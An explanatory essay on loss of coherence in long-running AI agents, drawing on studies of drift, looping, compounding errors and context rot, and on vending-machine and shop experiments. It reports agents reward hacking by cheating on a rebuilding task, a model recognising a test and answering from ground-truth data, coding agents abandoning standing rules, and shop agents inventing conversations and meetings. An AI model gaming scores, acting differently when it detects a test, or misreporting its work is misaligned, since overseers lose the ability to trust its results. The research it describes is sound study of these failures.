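# Loss of Coherence over Long Tasks as Evidence against General Capability in AI

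## The objection and the terms it uses

Loss of coherence over long tasks is a weakness of AI systems built on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A system with this weakness can carry out each step of a job and still fail at the whole job. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) put several models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The models had to order stock by email, fill the machine, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked how many units of each product remained, worked out average daily sales and noticed that it sold more at weekends. In its shortest run, the same model treated an order as delivered before the goods had arrived, failed to fill the machine and announced that it was closing the business. It could have waited or checked the stock again later that day.

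Models have improved a great deal since then, and the tests have become harder. In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had newer models run a simulated software start-up for 500 days. Most issued valid commands and database queries but often went bankrupt before the end. Only three finished with more than their starting $1 million, even in their best runs, and a program following fixed rules did better than any of them.

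Some people conclude from results like these that such models are not generally capable, however well they do on short tasks. This argument (the objection) depends partly on facts about how models behave over many steps and partly on a view of what general intelligence includes.

### Agents, scaffolds and context windows

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of a word in English. To get a model to do a job with many steps, developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop where it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, defines agents in nearly the same way, as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop".

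Suppose the job is to fix a bug in a program. The model receives the instruction and a list of tools, such as one that opens files and one that runs tests. It writes a request to open a file. Ordinary software, not the model, opens the file and adds its contents to the text. The model then reads all of the text again and writes its next request. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or its budget runs out.

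The ordinary software in this arrangement is called the scaffold. It gives the model tools, stores its notes, sends it reminders and gives it a way to continue. In the vending-machine test, whenever a model replied without using a tool, the scaffold sent a one-line reminder to continue the mission. Scaffolds vary, and one that suits a model badly can make the model look worse than it is. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, therefore picks a scaffold for each new model and adjusts it to remove spurious failures before the real test, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

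The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. It matters because an ordinary language model keeps nothing from one step to the next except the text in that window. Training gives the model general knowledge about wholesalers, but it can use the address of the wholesaler it wrote to yesterday only if that address is in the window. The models that Backlund and Petersson tested could accept between 100,000 and 2 million tokens, but in most of their experiments the scaffold showed the model only the latest 30,000 tokens, or about 22,000 words.

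Long jobs don't fit in a window of that size. A typical vending-machine run consumed around 25 million tokens, although most of this was probably the same text being reread, since the loop feeds the recent history back in at every turn (a thousand turns at 30,000 tokens make 30 million). A bigger window helps only up to a point. Anthropic reports that every model, to some degree, recalls information less accurately as its window fills up, an effect known as context rot. Part of the reason is that the transformer, the design these models are built on, relates every token to every other token. This makes *n*² pairs for *n* tokens, so a text ten times as long has a hundred times as many pairs for the model to keep track of. Models have also seen fewer long texts than short ones in training.

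When a task outgrows the context window, some of the text has to be removed. The crudest method is to drop the oldest text, as the vending-machine scaffold did. The agent then eventually loses details such as a supplier's email address unless it has written them down elsewhere. A gentler method, which engineers call compaction, is to summarise the text. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model summarises the history of the job, keeping design decisions and unsolved bugs and leaving out redundant tool output. It then continues in a fresh window that contains the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

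Agents can also keep notes outside the window. In Anthropic's example, a Claude agent playing *Pokémon* kept tallies across thousands of game steps. After its context was reset, it read its notes and continued training sessions that lasted hours. Alternatively, a main agent can hand part of the work to a second agent with an empty window, which works through the details and returns a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

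All of these methods lose information. Anthropic warns that heavy summarising can discard details whose importance becomes clear only later. An agent deep into a long job therefore works largely from a summary of its earlier work, usually written by the same model.

### Levels of general capability

Investors and governments make decisions that depend on what kind of work an AI system can take over, and they can't learn this from a list of test scores. So people sort systems into levels. The lowest is perhaps a tool that helps with single tasks, a higher one is a system that matches a skilled person at most intellectual work (often called artificial general intelligence), and above that is a system that surpasses everyone. A level combines many abilities into one grade, and the grade depends on how they are combined. A system that scores 95 out of 100 on nine abilities and 5 on the tenth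 has an excellent average of 86 but a minimum of 5. Someone who grades by the minimum will say that the system has not reached the level. There is a practical reason to grade this way, because the abilities needed in a real job depend on one another; a bookkeeper who can make any single entry correctly but loses track of which month it is cannot keep the books.

Long-term coherence is a natural candidate for the tenth ability. Backlund and Petersson observed in early 2025 that models had reached the level of people with doctorates in many academic fields, yet AI agents were not doing most of society's remote work, as one might have expected them to be. They cited John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had speculated that the missing ability was carrying out tasks over long periods.

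### The argument, premise by premise

Coherence means acting throughout a task in ways that fit the goal, the facts established so far and one's own earlier decisions. Sustained goal pursuit, which demands a little more, means keeping to a goal over a long period while revising plans and repairing mistakes.

1. Models lose coherence over long tasks.
2. The loss is the model's own and not an effect of its set-up.
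3. Sustained goal pursuit is part of general intelligence.

Conclusion: models that lose coherence over long tasks are not generally capable.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that the model itself lacks an ability, not merely that its notes file or context window is inadequate. Premise 3 connects this lack to general capability, but the conclusion follows only if "part" means a required part. If other strengths could make up for weakness at long tasks, as they would in an average, a model could fail at long tasks and still count as generally capable. The conclusion is also limited to particular models, because Premise 1 may be true of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and false of a model released two years later.

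The obvious way to test premise 1 is to run each model on a long task several times, because a single run may be lucky or unlucky. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and reported the worst result alongside the average. But scores alone don't show why a run failed. A company can go bankrupt because its manager forgot the plan or because the manager followed a bad plan to the end, and only the first is a loss of coherence. In *CEO-Bench*, better results were associated with skills such as finding hidden patterns in noisy data and forecasting delayed effects, so a poor result there could reflect weak forecasting. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to read the agent's logs.

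Testing Premise 2 requires experiments that keep the model fixed and change its set-up. If the failures go away with better notes or a different context window, the set-up caused them, but if they persist across many set-ups, the model is the more likely cause. Backlund and Petersson did this on a small scale by giving one model windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. They also had a person do the job for five hours through a chat interface, choosing tools as a model would, which helps check whether the interface itself makes the job impossible.

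The border between model and set-up is blurry, though. When an agent loses a fact because a summary left it out, the scaffold triggered the summary, but the model determined what to keep. Similarly, the scaffold provides a file for notes, but the model determines what goes into it.

The evidence on premise 3 consists of definitions of general intelligence, the reasons behind them, and comparisons with people, who also lose track of what they are doing and write things down. No test of a model can establish the premise. Chen and colleagues take a position on it when they write that human intelligence "goes beyond local execution", meaning that people accomplish much of what matters through long chains of decisions under uncertainty.

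### The reply from growing task horizons

The main reply to the objection is that models are quickly getting better at long tasks. It relies on a measure called the task horizon. A model's task horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a statistical fit predicts that the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours.

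METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The paper remarks that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps, which is close to where the objection starts.

Time horizons have grown steeply since then. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, cite an estimated 50% horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, at around 110 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. She does not take the twelve-hour estimate literally because its 95% confidence interval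 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the strongest recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, though most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates.

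Growth also seems to have sped up. METR's original paper found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than threefold per year. One of its main authors estimated in a note published by METR (2026) that the horizon grew about sixfold over the following nine months, and Faisal gives a current doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, which is about tenfold per year.

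The reply is aimed at premise 1. If long tasks demand coherence, then models that complete longer and longer tasks must be gaining it, and the failures seen in 2025 are evidence only about that year's models. In its paper, METR attributes the growth in task length partly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This gives the reply some support, because repairing mistakes is part of pursuing a goal over a long period.

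The hours in METR's task horizon are the time a human expert would need, and they express how hard the task is. The name "horizon" is easily misread as the length of time an agent can run unattended, and METR has had to correct this more than once. An agent that succeeds at a two-hour task typically finishes several times faster than the expert would. An agent can also run for a long time without having a long horizon. The vending-machine runs took five to ten hours of real time, with models older than o3. *The Agent Board* (2026), a paper on coordinating long-running agents, accordingly lists METR's horizon as a measure of task length at a given reliability and *Vending-Bench* as a measure of one agent's coherence over a long run.

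## Drift, looping and compounding errors told apart

Agents can lose coherence by drifting, by looping or by letting errors compound. To tell which happened, an observer needs the agent's log, which records each action, its result and often the agent's written reasoning.

### Three ways of losing coherence

Drift is a gradual move away from the assigned goal that nobody ordered and the agent did not decide on. For example, a firm asks an agent to find a cheap, reliable supplier of paper cups. The agent compares prices, then looks into the suppliers' factories, and by the evening it is compiling a history of the paper-cup industry. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly describes drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal through actions that may each be reasonable locally. To test for drift, an observer can grade each action by how well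 it serves the original goal. If the grades fall over time and no new instruction or recorded decision explains the fall, that suggests drift, although the agent may have had reasons it didn't write down.

Looping means repeating the same kind of action after it has stopped producing progress. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. The agent searched for an unvisited server and got the coordinates of one, then ran the same search twice more without marking that server as visited, so it got the same coordinates each time. *DeLoop* uses a test simple enough for a program to apply, which counts a step as looping if the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result. Repeated calls that return new results don't count, which is sensible because some tasks require regular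 checks, such as reading the mail every morning when running a business. But the test misses an agent that keeps rewording a hopeless search, and it counts a single accidental repeat. *TIDE* (2026) is stricter about single repeats, and counts a loop only if the agent returns to an earlier state and then immediately repeats the same cycle.

Compounding errors are mistakes that the agent does not repair and that make later steps more likely to fail. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that builds a database table early on and forgets to exclude deleted records. All its later analyses use that table, so their results come out too high. An evaluator can test for compounding by finding the first mistake and checking whether later steps relied on it. Rerunning the task from that point with the mistake corrected is an even better test.

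Whether an error leads to failure depends on whether the agent recovers from it. According to *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 36.9% of successful runs by research agents also contained errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces errors through 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of these runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those (about 63% of all the failed runs), no agent acted on it. Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents catch their mistakes.

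These failures can also cause one another. An agent that wrongly believes a file exists may try to open it thirty times.

### What they are mistaken for

An agent that lacks a skill will fail at long tasks that need it, but it will fail at short ones too. An evaluator can test for this by giving the same model the step that went wrong in a fresh context window, with correct information. If the model still fails, the length of the task was not the problem.

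A false statement is a loss of coherence only if it has consequences. If an agent gets a supplier's opening hours wrong in one email and never relies on them again, the error doesn't compound.

When an agent changes its plan for a good reason, its goal stays the same and the log contains new information that justifies the change, such as a price rise. This can look like drift because the agent's actions no longer match its original plan, but sticking to that plan would be less coherent.

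Gaming the score, or reward hacking, means getting a high score in a way the people who set the task did not intend. It can be very coherent. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, with rules against copying the original and going online. Some agents began cheating while the rules were still in the context window, before the first summary replaced their earlier history. The summaries often omitted the rules, but that cannot explain why the cheating began.

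Finally, a model may stop trying because the task looks like a test. Models can recognise tests. *LCM* (2026) quotes Claude Opus 4.6 writing, mid-task, that it had the answer from the "ground truth" dataset and that all 3,182 questions matched. In this case the model answered from memory rather than giving up, but a remark like this in the log should make an observer cautious about blaming a later lapse on lost coherence. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, so it helps to rerun the task with more realistic details.

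### An agent that stops ordering stock

An agent might run a vending machine well for sixty days and then stop ordering stock. The machine would empty within a week while the agent kept paying the daily fee. The final balance could be the same under each of the following explanations.

| Further fact | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Orders shrank over several weeks while the agent spent more and more time on cutting costs, and it never recorded a decision to stop ordering. | Drift |
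| Every day, the agent looks up the stock, reads that it is zero and looks it up again until the day ends. | Looping |
| On day 58, the agent recorded a delivery that had not arrived, and its later plans count those goods as stock. | Compounding errors |
| A new copy of the model, with the same sales figures and no history, also can't work out what to order. | Missing skill |
| The supplier doubled its prices, and the agent calculated that it would lose money on every sale. | Good reason to change plan |
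| The run is about to end, and the score counts cash but not unsold goods. | Gaming the score |
| The agent writes that the customers are simulated and that nothing depends on the outcome. | Giving up because the task looks like a test |

If the agent had recorded the false delivery on day 58 but corrected it the next morning, this would be a single false statement, and the observer would have to look for another cause. Perhaps the hardest case is one where a summary omitted the supplier's address, because the observer then has to find out whether the agent could still have looked it up in its old emails.

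Something similar happened in *CEO-Bench*, the simulated start-up. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 tried many things early on, built up cash reserves and then became more passive. It lost all its customers partway through the simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 turned to cutting spending and saving cash even earlier. The agents were graded on the cash they held at the end, so saving it served the goal, even if it was a poor strategy. Their behavior looks like drift, but calling it that would require evidence that the agent had stopped considering whether spending more would pay off.

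### Experiments on goal drift

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) avoids this ambiguity with a stock-trading simulation in which two goals require opposite purchases. The agent manages a portfolio and receives a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step covers three months. During the simulation, the agent reads news about more profitable competitors and emails from unhappy investors, but nobody orders it to change its goal. The drift score is how much less of its budget the agent puts into stocks that fit its goal when it is under this pressure. If the share is 80% without the pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

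The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each experiment. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit-maximising goal. Drift nearly disappeared when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal".

In a harder version, the agent first pursued the opposite goal as a means to an end, then had to switch back. Drift now increased with the length of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though the model sometimes failed to sell a few of the old stocks.

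Drift seems to have depended little on how much text separated the agents from their instructions. When the researchers replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, drift fell sharply for almost every model. They then restored the original messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings, and drift increased with the number of replies. The agents seem to have been imitating their own earlier behaviour, but the evidence for this is only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

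*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure alone, all of them showed practically no drift over 30 steps, while GPT-4o mini still drifted. But most of the newer models drifted at times when they had to switch goals. Most ended with little drift, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. When another test reversed the goal partway through, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new one. The newer models also had to take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so after a long goal-switching phase. Several other models identified the right goal and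 invested new money accordingly but kept the wrong stocks they already had. Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the instructions stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

Programming agents show a different pattern. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), Saebo, Gibson and colleagues gave agents 12 programming requests in a row and a standing rule, such as favouring speed over repeated security checks. Comments in the code argued against the rule. GPT-5 mini obeyed the speed rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth request, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it. Agents generally abandoned rules that conflicted with security or privacy more readily than rules that protected them.

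But these violations may not be drift. A second model checked the logs for violations that the agent had explicitly planned, and also found them in every GPT-5 mini run by the ninth request. On the definition used here, an agent that decides to break a rule because colleagues warn of a security hole is disobeying, perhaps for a good reason, rather than drifting. The number of warnings also grows with the number of requests, so the experiment can't separate the effects of a long task from those of repeated persuasion.

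### Accuracy as the context grows

Context rot, the loss of accuracy as the context window fills up, might also make agents lose track of a task. *Context Rot* (2025), a report by Chroma, which makes databases for AI applications, describes this loss in tests of 18 models, even on simple tasks.

Longer texts usually contain more distractions. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of length from that of distraction by inserting filler between the facts and the question in short problems, and checking that the model can still find both. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could repeat the facts and the question word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy at solving them was 24.2% lower than without filler. The loss varied greatly between models. With only blank spaces as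 filler, GPT-4o lost 1 percentage point on these problems and Claude 3.5 lost 67.6. Accuracy fell even when the researchers masked the filler, so that the model could not see it and only a gap in the position numbers remained.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) objects that models are never trained on text with such gaps, so the gap itself may hurt performance. Liu's test hides one fact, such as a river's secret code, in a long text. At 32,000 tokens, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code 96% to 99% of the time when the rest of the text was neutral and visible, but only about half the time when it was masked. When the rest consisted of similar statements, some giving the same river a different code, accuracy was between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

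This result may matter a lot for agents, whose logs are full of competing statements. After a hundred days, the log of a vending-machine business might contain a hundred stock counts for the same drink, ninety-nine of them out of date. If Liu is right, those outdated counts hurt accuracy more than the log's length does. But Liu tested only models with at most 3 billion parameters, on one artificial task. Length may still hurt reasoning, since 4,096 tokens of blank padding lowered the same model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 59.1% to 36.0%.

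Newer models cope better with long inputs, though not all do. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that padded a set of puzzles from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000. GPT-5.5's accuracy went from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%, and neither change was statistically significant. In *ATLAS* (2026), which covers 26 models, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had no such sudden drop. *General Decision Models* (2026) finds that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 still lose accuracy as inputs get longer and use facts in the middle least.

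A task's difficulty matters as well as its length. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on artificial tasks with 128,000 tokens of text, but every model's performance collapsed when the tasks became harder. So a model that can find a fact in a long text may still be unable to reason about everything in it.

### When a summary replaces the history

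Agents on long jobs often work from summaries of their earlier steps, and this makes loops more common. Chen, Singh and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tasks that require many tool calls. It looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% when the scaffold summarised the history whenever it exceeded 4,096 tokens. They also took 300 histories and compared the agent's next action with and without the record of its latest tool call. The agent repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% of the time without it.

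So missing information causes many loops, but not all of them. Even with summaries, a quarter of the runs repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context. Larger models loop as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped less than the other Gemini models when it had its full history, but its looping rate nearly tripled with summaries. Its looping runs failed 48% of the time, compared with 12% for the others.

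Loops may often be a symptom of being stuck rather than the cause of failure. Training Qwen3-8B to avoid them cut the share of runs with loops from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. The same training helped the larger Qwen3-32B more, raising its success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%.

Summaries can also lose part of the goal. In the program-rebuilding experiment, Salle and colleagues counted how many of the three rules against cheating each summary omitted. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. This is a clear case of compounding errors, because each summary draws on the one before and nothing restores a lost rule. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

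The task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly depended on how early the scaffold began summarising the conversation. The agents could reread their files to check their progress, but the rules existed only in the conversation. An agent can therefore score well even after losing part of its assignment.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model can fail in the same way every time or in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. Say the right answer to a question is A, and a model answers it thirty times. If it always picks B, its error is consistent, which statisticians call bias. If it switches between B, C and D, much of its error is inconsistent, which they call variance. The two add up to the total:

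error = bias² + variance

The study's measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error, with both summed over all questions. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was inconsistent. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more inconsistent.

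Even this doesn't show that length causes inconsistency, since a model that is already confused may reason for longer. Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy, and the inconsistent share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced it, but agents can rarely average their actions, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

The measure is also easy to misread. It is a share of total error, so it can rise while a model improves. If total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and variance falls from 0.20 to 0.08, the inconsistent share rises from 50% to 80%. The measure also compares separate runs, whereas coherence here concerns what happens within a single run. An agent that drifts from cutting emissions to making money in all thirty runs would count as perfectly consistent.

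### Which failures depend on length

Wang and colleagues lengthened tasks by adding steps that an agent could not skip or by joining several tasks together. They tested GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success rates held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few additions on websites and with robots, and after more with operating systems and databases, so there was no single length at which agents broke down. But even an agent with a constant error rate would complete fewer of the longer tasks, because they offer more opportunities to fail.

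Wang and colleagues used the logs to classify forgotten instructions, accumulated errors and lack of memory as failures that occur mainly in long tasks. They found that bad plans, false assumptions and misread instructions also occur in short tasks and often get worse in long ones.

The other experiments suggest a somewhat different division, in which running out of context window and the repeated summarising that follows depend on length. Compounding errors merely become visible in long tasks. A model may make the same mistake in a short task, but the task ends before the mistake can affect later steps. Looping can happen even in short tasks. Qwen3-8B looped in 29% of runs that averaged only 12 steps, with its whole history in context. Drift depends mostly on what the agent has read and done, and a long stretch of meaningless text produced little drift.

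Premise 1 is therefore true of many models released up to early 2026, if it means that they lose coherence during long tasks and not that length alone causes the loss. It is less certain for the newest models. The drift experiments and the study of inconsistent errors include no model released after 2025. In the trading simulation, the 2025 models resisted pressure almost completely, but some drifted when they had to switch goals, and more drifted after taking over from a weaker model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, still lists as an open question whether reliability over long tasks scales at all.

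## What happened when models ran businesses

Running a small business is a good test of coherence because each task is easy but the tasks depend on one another for months. Andon Labs, the company that Backlund and Petersson founded, has put AI agents in charge of simulated and real businesses since early 2025. Some of its first agents gave up within weeks. By late 2026, its best agents could run a simulated business profitably for a year, but agents running new real businesses were still losing money.

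### The first vending machines

In the original *Vending-Bench*, the agent starts with $500 and a machine with twelve slots. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and emails them, and another model writes their replies using real information about each company. An order must include the products, the quantities, the delivery address and an account number, and the goods arrive a few days later. A sub-agent stands in for the human helper who would fill the machine, set the prices and collect the cash. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the range of products, the weekday, the season and the weather. A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily $2 fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, counting cash and unsold stock.

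Backlund and Petersson tested nine models, five times each. These are the results for five of the models and for the one person who tried the job.

| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Day sales stopped (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
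| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged more than two and a half times the person's result, but its net worth grew in only three of its five runs, and in one run it sold nothing. The person was still selling on day 67, when the five hours ran out, whereas every model, on average, stopped selling before its runs ended. The person thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they played, but they played only once, which isn't enough to confirm that.

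Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run went wrong when the agent assumed a delivery had arrived. The supplier's email gave an expected date but no time, and the agent told its sub-agent to fill the machine that morning, before the goods had come in. When the sub-agent reported an error, the agent searched for emergency contacts and emailed an executive team that did not exist. It also wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the business, and it decided to close down.

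The simulation went on charging $2 a day. The agent treated the charges as theft and tried to report them to the FBI. When the scaffold reminded it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and no mission was left. Later replies imitated an entry in a crime database and a notice about the laws of physics, and the final one was empty. The run took 1,076 messages but covered only about 18 simulated days. The agent still had $476 by its own count, enough to place another order.

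Claude 3.5 Haiku lost coherence over one order worth $272.50. It checked its storage once, before the goods had arrived, and decided that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. From then on it emailed the supplier every day. At first it gave 30 days' notice of legal action, but it kept shortening the notice until the supplier had one second to pay $30,926.50. The goods had arrived long before, but the model never checked again. It threatened "total nuclear legal intervention" while the daily fee used up its money.

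Both runs began with a compounding error and ended in a loop. Other runs failed differently. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blamed poor sales on the machine's location and started looking into permits and other business models, when the real problem was that it did not know how to stock the machine. In another, o3-mini began writing the names of its tools in ordinary sentences instead of calling them, and achieved nothing for about 1,300 messages. Models rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did in one run. It declared that its business had failed, and more than 800 messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email, had the machine filled and made some sales.

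Stronger and weaker models usually made the same first mistake, which was to expect a delivery too early. Their main weakness was that they couldn't recover from this small error.

### Whether a full context window was to blame

Backlund and Petersson found evidence against the idea that the agents failed because they had too much text to read. GPT-4o mini did worse with larger context windows, but it still declined with a window of only 10,000 tokens. Across all nine models, the average day on which sales stopped correlated only weakly with the average day on which the 30,000-token window filled up (0.167, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

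That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, but its context window didn't fill up until day 111. Without it, the remaining eight models give a correlation of about 0.81. Even that wouldn't prove that full windows cause failure, because an agent that writes little each day takes longer to fill its window and also gets through more days in 2,000 messages. The day its window fills and the day it stops selling would therefore tend to rise together anyway.

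Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context window filled up and its input stopped growing, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its window was full. Growing input does not easily explain either model's failure. Forgetting is harder to rule out, because the scaffold drops the oldest text once the window is full. In the runs that Backlund and Petersson describe in detail, though, the trouble usually started when the agent misread a recent email about a delivery.

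### A real shop at Anthropic

Real customers are less predictable than simulated ones, and some try to take advantage of the seller. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Employees of Andon Labs restocked the fridge.

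The shop lost money, mostly through bad decisions. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others made similar requests, and the agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also let employees talk it into discounts and gave some items away. A shopkeeper with a perfect memory could make all of these mistakes by being too eager to please, so they are weak evidence of incoherence.

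The discount codes are better evidence. An employee asked whether a staff discount made sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March 2025 the agent invented a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. When an employee told it that no such person existed, it threatened to look for another restocking service, and it later claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it was a language model, it sent a series of alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fools' Day, and it went back to work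 after recording a meeting with security that never took place. According to its notes, security had explained that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human.

Anthropic does not know what triggered this episode or how the agent recovered. It was certainly a loss of coherence, since the agent contradicted basic facts about its own situation for a night and a morning. Unlike the worst vending-machine runs, the episode ended without anyone restarting the agent, although the agent only replaced one false belief with another.

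### What changed in the second phase

The shop did better after Anthropic changed its model, tools and instructions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on the second phase, describes a move to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. The agent now had a customer database, a web browser, a tool for setting itself reminders and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

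Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes, and compares them to the procedures that help a company's staff avoid common mistakes. It also added two agents. One, Clothius, designed and ordered printed clothing and other merchandise, and many of its products made a decent profit. The other, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and was supposed to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash approved lenient treatment for customers about eight times as often as it refused it, perhaps because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper.

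Cash and Claudius also drifted off task. On some nights they messaged each other until morning, and their talk shifted from sales targets to "eternal transcendence". Firmer instructions eventually stopped this.

Because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model. People still had to rescue the agents from awkward situations with customers. For example, when an employee claimed without evidence that his part of the company had voted on a name for the chief executive, Claudius announced that another employee, Mihir, was the actual chief executive.

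The *Wall Street Journal* also tried the system in its newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters were looking for ways to get things for free, so the agent probably failed because it was gullible, as before.

### A simulated year in 2026

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a longer and harder version of the simulation. It simulates a full year and takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders, and is told that it will be scored by its bank balance at the end of the year.

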